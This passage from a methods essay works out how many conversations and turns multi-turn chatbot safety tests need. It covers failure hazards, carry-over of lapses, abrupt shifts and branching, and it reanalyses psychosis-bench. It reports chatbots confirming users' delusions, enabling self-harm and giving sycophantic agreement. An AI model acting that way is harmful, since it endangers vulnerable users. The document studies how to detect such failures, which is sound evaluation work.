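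standard error of the log hazard ratio = √(1 / d_A + 1 / d_B)

Detecting that one model's hazard is double another's with 80% power takes roughly 70 to 75 failures across both models. If the hazards are 2% and 4% per turn, 79 conversations of up to 20 turns with each model will produce enough failures. If they are 0.1% and 0.2%, testers need about 1,240 conversations with each model, or nearly 50,000 turns in total. The same calculation applies when testing whether a single model's hazard doubles between early and late turns. Testers can get more failures from fewer conversations by using harder scenarios, but the results then describe those scenarios and not ordinary use.

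### What psychosis-bench can detect

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a test of whether chatbots reinforce delusions. It has 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns, in which a user moves from ordinary curiosity or loneliness to acting on a delusion. Eight models each went through every scenario once, giving 128 conversations and 1,536 turns. From turn 4 onwards, a judge scored how far the replies confirmed the delusion (0 to 2). From turn 7, it also scored how far the replies enabled harm (0 to 2) and whether they directed the user to help.

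The 16 scenarios form eight pairs, each with an explicit and an implicit version. In the explicit version, the user openly states the delusion and the harmful intent, whereas in the implicit version the requests sound harmless. For example, in an implicit version, a user who wants to jump from a height asks about tall buildings with public access. The first three turns are identical in both versions, so the test has fewer than 16 independent scenarios.

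The published standard deviations are enough to estimate the design effect. GPT-4o offered help in an average of 1.75 of the six scored turns per conversation, with a standard deviation of 2.27. If the turns were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.11. The observed variance is 4.2 times as large, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.36 to 0.58 for the other seven models. Each model's 96 scored turns are therefore equivalent to about 23 to 34 independent ones. This fits what Au Yeung and colleagues observed, that a model that has offered help once keeps offering it if the delusion continues.

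The sample is large enough to detect the biggest differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26 for confirming delusions and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.34, a difference far larger than chance would explain. But GPT-5 averaged 0.42, only 0.16 more than Claude Sonnet 4. If the two models' scores correlated at 0.5 across scenarios, detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 66 scenarios.

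The main comparison, between explicit and implicit scenarios, is also less certain than the reported p-values suggest. Models offered help in 2.89 turns per explicit conversation and 1.55 turns per implicit one. Au Yeung and colleagues report p-values of 0.001 or less for this difference and for the differences in confirming delusions and enabling harm. Those values are consistent with treating the results as 64 independent pairs (eight models times eight scenario pairs), but all eight models received the same scenario pairs, so their results may not be independent. If the models' differences within a scenario pair correlated at 0.3, the p-values would be about 0.005 for offering help, 0.03 for confirming delusions and 0.08 for enabling harm. A simple remedy is to average the eight models' differences within each scenario pair and test the eight averages.

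Au Yeung and colleagues plot the scores turn by turn for the best and worst models, but 16 conversations can reveal only steep trends. With nine scored turns each and the same ratio of noise to slope variation as in the earlier example, they would give 80% power only for a change of at least about half a point on the 0-to-2 scale between turns 4 and 12. Detecting that example's mean slope of 0.02 would take 377 conversations per model. Even a clear trend could come from the script, which gets more alarming with each phase.

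Sixteen conversations per model are too few to estimate the rate of a rare failure precisely. Claude Sonnet 4 offered no help at all in one of its 16 conversations, a rate of 6% with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 30%. Even with no failures in 16 conversations, the upper limit would have been 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered no help in 11 of 16. Its interval is also wide, from 41% to 89%, but the failure is common even at the lower limit.

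## Data needed for carry-over effects and change points

A formula gives the number of conversations needed to test for a straight-line trend. Few models of carry-over have such a formula, because neighbouring scores depend on each other and conversations can differ in their typical scores, their noise and the strength of their carry-over. Researchers therefore usually simulate a planned study many times and count how often they detect the effect.

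### Estimating power by simulation

Lafit, Adolf and colleagues, in *Selection of the Number of Participants in Intensive Longitudinal Studies*, explain this method for experience sampling and provide free software for it. In a conversation test, it would work as follows:

1. Choose the model that will analyse the real data and the smallest effect worth detecting, such as an average carry-over (φ) of 0.1.
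2. Give every other quantity in the model a plausible value.
3. Generate an artificial data set of, say, 50 conversations of 20 turns. For each conversation, draw a norm and a φ at random, then build up the scores turn by turn, adding new noise each time.
4. Fit the model to the artificial data and record whether it detects the effect.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The share of data sets in which the model detects the effect is the power.
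6. Try other numbers of conversations and turns until the power reaches 80%.

If the true power is 80%, the power estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 data sets and 4 points with 100. Another run with φ set to zero is worthwhile, because an effect should then appear in only 5% of data sets. Testers can also add complications that the model ignores, such as judge errors or differences between scenarios, to see how much they worsen the results.

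For a carry-over model, the pilot study in step 2 has to estimate the spread of the conversations' norms, the size of the noise, the spread of φ between conversations and the share of turns without a usable score. If the scores are pass/fail, testers also need the failure rate and the judge's error rates. They should base the target effect in step 1 on how large an effect would matter, not on the pilot's results.

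Cole, Abitante and colleagues (2025) show in *Practical Problems Estimating and Reporting Power When Hypotheses Are Embedded* that these background values can change power substantially. They simulated a regression with 200 participants and two predictors, and kept the effect of the predictor of interest at 0.30. Power was 99.9% when the two predictors were nearly unrelated and the second one predicted the outcome well. It was 78.4% when the predictors were strongly correlated and the second one predicted the outcome poorly. Because a planner's choice of background values can change the power estimate this much, Cole and colleagues recommend running the simulation with the highest and lowest plausible values and reporting the whole range.

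A range is especially important when failures are rare. If a pilot of 20 conversations with 20 turns each contains eight failures, the estimated failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.9% and 3.9%, even if the failures are independent. Testers would need more than four times as many conversations at the lower rate as at the higher rate to collect the same number of failures.

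Simulation is also useful after a study for interpreting negative results. *Everyday State Attachment*, which used DSEM to study moment-to-moment changes in how secure people feel in their relationships, ran 500 simulations based on its estimates and pattern of missing answers. The smallest correlations the study could reliably detect between features such as a person's norm and carry-over were 0.28 to 0.36, so it could easily have missed weaker ones.

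### Sample sizes that psychologists recommend for DSEM

Simulations by psychologists can give testers a first idea of how much data they need. Schultzberg and Muthén (2018), in *Number of Subjects and Time Points Needed for Multilevel Time-Series Analysis*, simulated first-order autoregressive models of varying complexity with different numbers of people and time points. Samples with many people and few time points performed substantially better than samples with few people and many time points. This is convenient for AI testers, who can usually add conversations more easily than they can lengthen existing ones and keep them realistic.

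Bolzenkötter, Neubauer and Koval (2025) applied these results in *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination, Negative Affect*. They interpreted the simulations as showing that 50 to 75 people with 50 to 75 time points each are enough to estimate within-person effects with little bias. They planned for 150 people and 80 surveys each, but ended up with 91 people, who completed about 63 surveys each. They considered 91 people too few to study differences between people, so they dropped those questions.

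*How low can you go*, a study of training for therapists, also had more power to detect effects within people than differences between groups. In its simulations, 75 people measured 32 times gave 80% power to detect a small effect within people (0.12), but some groups would have had to differ by almost a full standard deviation (0.98) for the study to detect the difference. A conversation test of that size might show that lapses persist but be too small to show whether they persist longer with one model than with another.

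In *How many assessment points (waves) in*, a thread on the forum of the statistics program Mplus, Hamedi (2019) asked whether three or four time points would be enough for DSEM. Muthén, one of the method's developers, replied that DSEM needs at least ten but is intended for more than 20. For fewer than five, he recommended a simpler model, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model.

Even with the simpler model, a large sample doesn't always make up for a short series. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (Dang and Ma, 2026) simulated studies of 500 to 10,000 people with three to five measurements each. The simulations tested for cross-lagged effects, the kind a user might have on a model's next reply. When most of the variation lay between people, some designs had less than 80% power to detect an effect of 0.07 even with 10,000 people. A five-turn sycophancy test could have the same problem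 if some scenarios nearly always produce agreement and others almost never do. A failure to find influence from one turn to the next may then be inconclusive, however many conversations the test includes.

Models need more data when they allow one variable to change how strongly another carries over. Testers could use such a model to ask whether a chatbot's lapses last longer when the user is distressed. *Modeling within-level latent interaction effects in multilevel vector-autoregressive models* (Holtmann and Koslowski, 2025) recommends at least 50 people with 50 time points each if the effects are the same for everyone, though 25 time points are enough for medium-sized effects. If the effects differ between people, the minimum rises to 100 people with 100 time points each.

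DSEM can also include hidden states to model a conversation that switches between, for example, a safe and an unsafe pattern. Andriamiarana, Kilian and colleagues (2023), in *On the Requirements of Non-linear Dynamic Latent Class SEM*, simulated such models with 10, 25, 50 or 75 people and 10, 25 or 50 time points. Good estimates required at least 50 people with at least 25 time points each. They also advise against very wide prior distributions for the quantities that describe differences between people, especially variances. The prior strongly influences the estimates when samples are small, and a very wide prior makes unrealistically large differences plausible.

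In *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling*, Faleh, Morelli and colleagues (2025) teach the same kind of model using data from 57 patients over 15 therapy sessions. That is fewer than the 25 time points that Andriamiarana and colleagues recommend, even though Andriamiarana also co-wrote the tutorial. The data are suitable for teaching but aren't evidence that 15 turns are enough for testing. Faleh and colleagues warn that a badly defined switching rule can prevent the software from reaching a stable answer or make its estimates unreliable. They recommend building the model in stages and deciding in advance what distinguishes the states.

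A study can still be useful when some scores are missing. In simulations for *Multiple imputation of missing data in multilevel ecological momentary assessments*, data from 30 people at ten time points gave reasonable estimates of most within-person effects, even with 30% of the data missing. The model was simple, since only people's average levels differed. The analysis also had to account for which person each missing value belonged to. When it didn't, some error bars remained wrong even with more data. *Dynamic Structural Equation Models with Missing Data* examines the same problem in models of two variables that influence each other, and shows researchers how to simulate their own pattern of missing data. In a conversation test, scores can be missing because the judge's verdict is inconclusive or the simulated user leaves, for example.

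### Many conversations, few turns and rare failures

Conversation tests easily reach the recommended number of participants but often have fewer time points than recommended. SYCON-Bench, psychosis-bench, *Lost in Delusion* and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* all stop after 5 to 20 turns, so none reaches 25.

For estimating the average carry-over, short conversations are less of a handicap than they might seem. With N conversations of T turns, the variance of the estimate is roughly:

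(τ² + (1 − φ²) / (T − 2)) / N

Here τ is the standard deviation of φ between conversations. The formula has T − 2 because the first turn has no predecessor and estimating the conversation's norm uses up about one more turn of information. The table gives the approximate number of conversations needed to detect an average φ of 0.1 with 80% power if τ is also 0.1. It assumes graded scores, latent centring and a judge that rereads the conversation for every reply.

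| Turns per conversation | Conversations needed | Replies to score | Turns of text to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 1,050 | 5,775 |
| 20 | 51 | 1,020 | 10,710 |
| 50 | 24 | 1,200 | 30,600 |

All three designs need between 1,000 and 1,200 replies, because each reply after the first adds one comparison with the reply before it, whether at turn 5 or turn 45. Longer conversations are far more informative about trends, though, at least up to about 20 turns.

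Short conversations make it hard for testers to measure how carry-over differs between conversations. With 20 turns per conversation, only about 15% of the variation in the estimates for single conversations reflects real differences, and the rest is noise. The share that reflects real differences rises to a third with 50 turns and half with about 100. Testers can use thousands of short conversations to show that carry-over varies, but not to identify the conversations in which a lapse would last longest.

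Most of the simulations above also assume continuous scores, which contain much more information than rare failures. Suppose a graded score has a carry-over of 0.3 in every conversation. In theory, about five conversations of 20 turns are enough to detect it. If testers record only whether each reply fails, and the worst 20% of replies count as failures, the reply after a failure also fails 33% of the time, and they need about 16 conversations. If only the worst 2% count as failures, the reply after a failure also fails 8% of the time. Testers then need about 80 replies that directly follow a failure, which takes roughly 210 conversations. If a failure itself provokes further failures, the effect may be larger and easier to find. This is another good reason to keep graded scores and apply thresholds afterwards.

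Rare events also undermine the recommendation for models with hidden states. Fifty conversations of 25 turns contain 1,200 steps from one turn to the next. If a safe conversation has a 2% chance of becoming unsafe at each step, the data will include about 20 switches. If the chance is 0.2%, there will be only two or three, far too few to estimate how often switches happen or what the unsafe state looks like.

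The people in these simulations are also independent of each other, so the recommended numbers may be too low for tests that reuse scenarios, because conversations from the same scenario are related. Simulations usually fit the same statistical model that generated their data, so their recommendations are optimistic for language models, whose replies can depend on the whole conversation.

### Dividing a fixed budget

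*Finding the Optimal Number of Persons (N) and Time Points (T)* (2023) introduces a free app that searches for the most powerful design a budget allows. It calculates the total cost as:

budget = cost per person × N + cost per measurement × T × N

For each value of T it tries, the app works out how many people the budget allows and calculates the power. It covers seven common models of carry-over and assumes the process is stationary. It also relies on an approximation that may be less accurate in small samples. Because the inputs are uncertain, the paper suggests rerunning the search with different inputs, such as half and double the originals.

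For conversations, the cost formula needs a further term if the judge rereads the full history at every turn, because it then reads T(T + 1) / 2 turns of text per conversation. If reading is the only cost, the ten-turn design in the table above is the cheapest of the three. But if each conversation also needs a new scenario that costs as much as reading 500 turns, the ten-turn design costs the equivalent of reading about 58,000 turns, the 20-turn design 36,000 and the 50-turn design 43,000. When scenarios are expensive, longer conversations can therefore reduce the total cost, but only up to a certain length.

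### Turns needed to confirm a shift

To confirm an abrupt shift in a single conversation, testers need enough turns on both sides of it. If they know in advance where the shift would occur, for example because the script contains a particular message there, they can compare the average scores before and after it. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of turns needed on each side is:

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / δ²

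Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores on each side of the change point, and δ is the size of the shift. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 16 turns on each side. Carry-over multiplies this number by roughly (1 + φ) / (1 − φ), because neighbouring turns repeat some of the same information. The number rises to 30 when φ is 0.3 and to about 47 when φ is 0.5.

A 20-turn conversation with a shift in the middle has only ten turns on each side, which gives about 60% power to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Late shifts are harder to confirm because at least eight turns must follow a shift of that size, however many came before it. A 20-turn test therefore can't reliably confirm a shift at turn 17.

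For pass/fail scores, the corresponding formula is:

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 30% takes about 23 turns on each side of the change. This rough estimate is optimistic because it treats small counts of failures as normally distributed. Fisher's exact test, which avoids this assumption, has about 72% power with 23 turns on each side and reaches 80% with about 30. With ten turns on each side, its power is only 12%, so it will usually miss even this fifteenfold increase in a 20-turn conversation with one reply per turn.

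Still more turns are needed when the location of the change is unknown, because the analyst has to guard against false alarms at every turn where it could have happened. The simplest protection is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of turns searched. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 36 turns on each side, instead of 16. This correction is stricter than necessary because tests at neighbouring turns give similar results, so shuffling the scores to set the threshold would reduce the number of turns somewhat.

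If the shift comes at the same message in every conversation, testers can pool turns across conversations. Eight conversations with two turns on each side of the message provide 16 turns before it and 16 after. Pooling shows the message's average effect. If the effect varies between conversations, testers would need more of them, and they still couldn't say with confidence which ones had shifted.

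### What branching saves

Branching provides the extra replies without lengthening the conversation. If testers sample ten replies at each turn, three turns on each side of a shift give 30 replies per side. That is more than the 23 needed, and enough for the exact test to reach 80% power. Testers can then examine a shift at turn 13 using only turns 10 to 15.

Sampling several replies at each turn requires more calls to language models. An ordinary 20-turn conversation takes 60 calls, because the user simulator, the chatbot and the judge each make one per turn. With ten replies at every turn, the chatbot and the judge make 200 calls each, for a total of 420. It takes fewer calls to run the ordinary conversation first, scan it for a possible shift, and then sample ten more replies at each of the three turns on either side. This adds 60 replies and 60 judgements, for a total of 180 calls.

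Three turns on each side of the shift are enough only if the chance of failure is about the same at all three. Replies to one history measure the risk at that turn only, and a single provocative message may make that risk unusually high. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the variation among replies on the same side comes from differences between turns. With ten replies per turn, the design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and testers need about seven turns on each side. They should also look at the failure rate at each turn separately, because an average can hide a brief failure. If the rate is 90% at turn 13 and close to zero at turns 14 and 15, the overall rate after the shift is about 30%, even though the model failed on one message and then recovered.

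Branching also reduces the number of paired histories that testers need to measure carry-over. The two histories in a pair are identical except for one reply, which is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Suppose the failure rate at the next turn is always 5% after the safe reply and averages 25% after the unsafe one, and the difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The test then needs about 47 pairs and 94 new replies with one reply per history, or about 11 pairs and 220 new replies with ten. Using ten replies per history makes sense if a person has to write or check each pair, but using one costs less if software can produce the pairs automatically.

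### Minimum designs for the four questions

The table lists the methods for each question and the smallest sensible designs. The numbers hold for independent conversations, 80% power and the effect sizes given, so testers who expect smaller effects or reuse scenarios will need more data.

| Question | Method | Minimum sensible design | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety gradually decline? | Growth curve with random slopes | About 80 conversations of 20 turns, for an average change of 0.02 standard deviations per turn | Harder messages or more judge errors in later turns look like a decline |
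| When does the first failure come? | Survival analysis with a hazard for each turn | 70 to 75 failures in total, to detect that one model's hazard is double another's. This takes about 80 conversations of up to 20 turns per model if the hazards are 2% and 4%, and about 1,240 if they are 0.1% and 0.2% | Differences in difficulty between scenarios make the hazard appear to fall |
| Does one lapse lead to another? | DSEM for logs; reruns with one reply altered for tests | DSEM: about 50 conversations of 20 turns with graded scores, for an average carry-over of 0.1. Reruns: about 11 pairs of histories with ten replies each, for a rise from 5% to 25% | In DSEM, a lasting influence such as the user's distress looks like carry-over. In reruns, the altered reply may be one the model would never write |
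| Does safety shift abruptly? | Change-point scan, then branching around the suspected turn | For graded scores, 16 turns on each side of a known turn, for a shift of one standard deviation. For pass/fail scores, three turns on each side with ten replies each, for a rise from 2% to 30% | A search over many turns finds shifts by chance, and a steady decline or carry-over can look like a shift |
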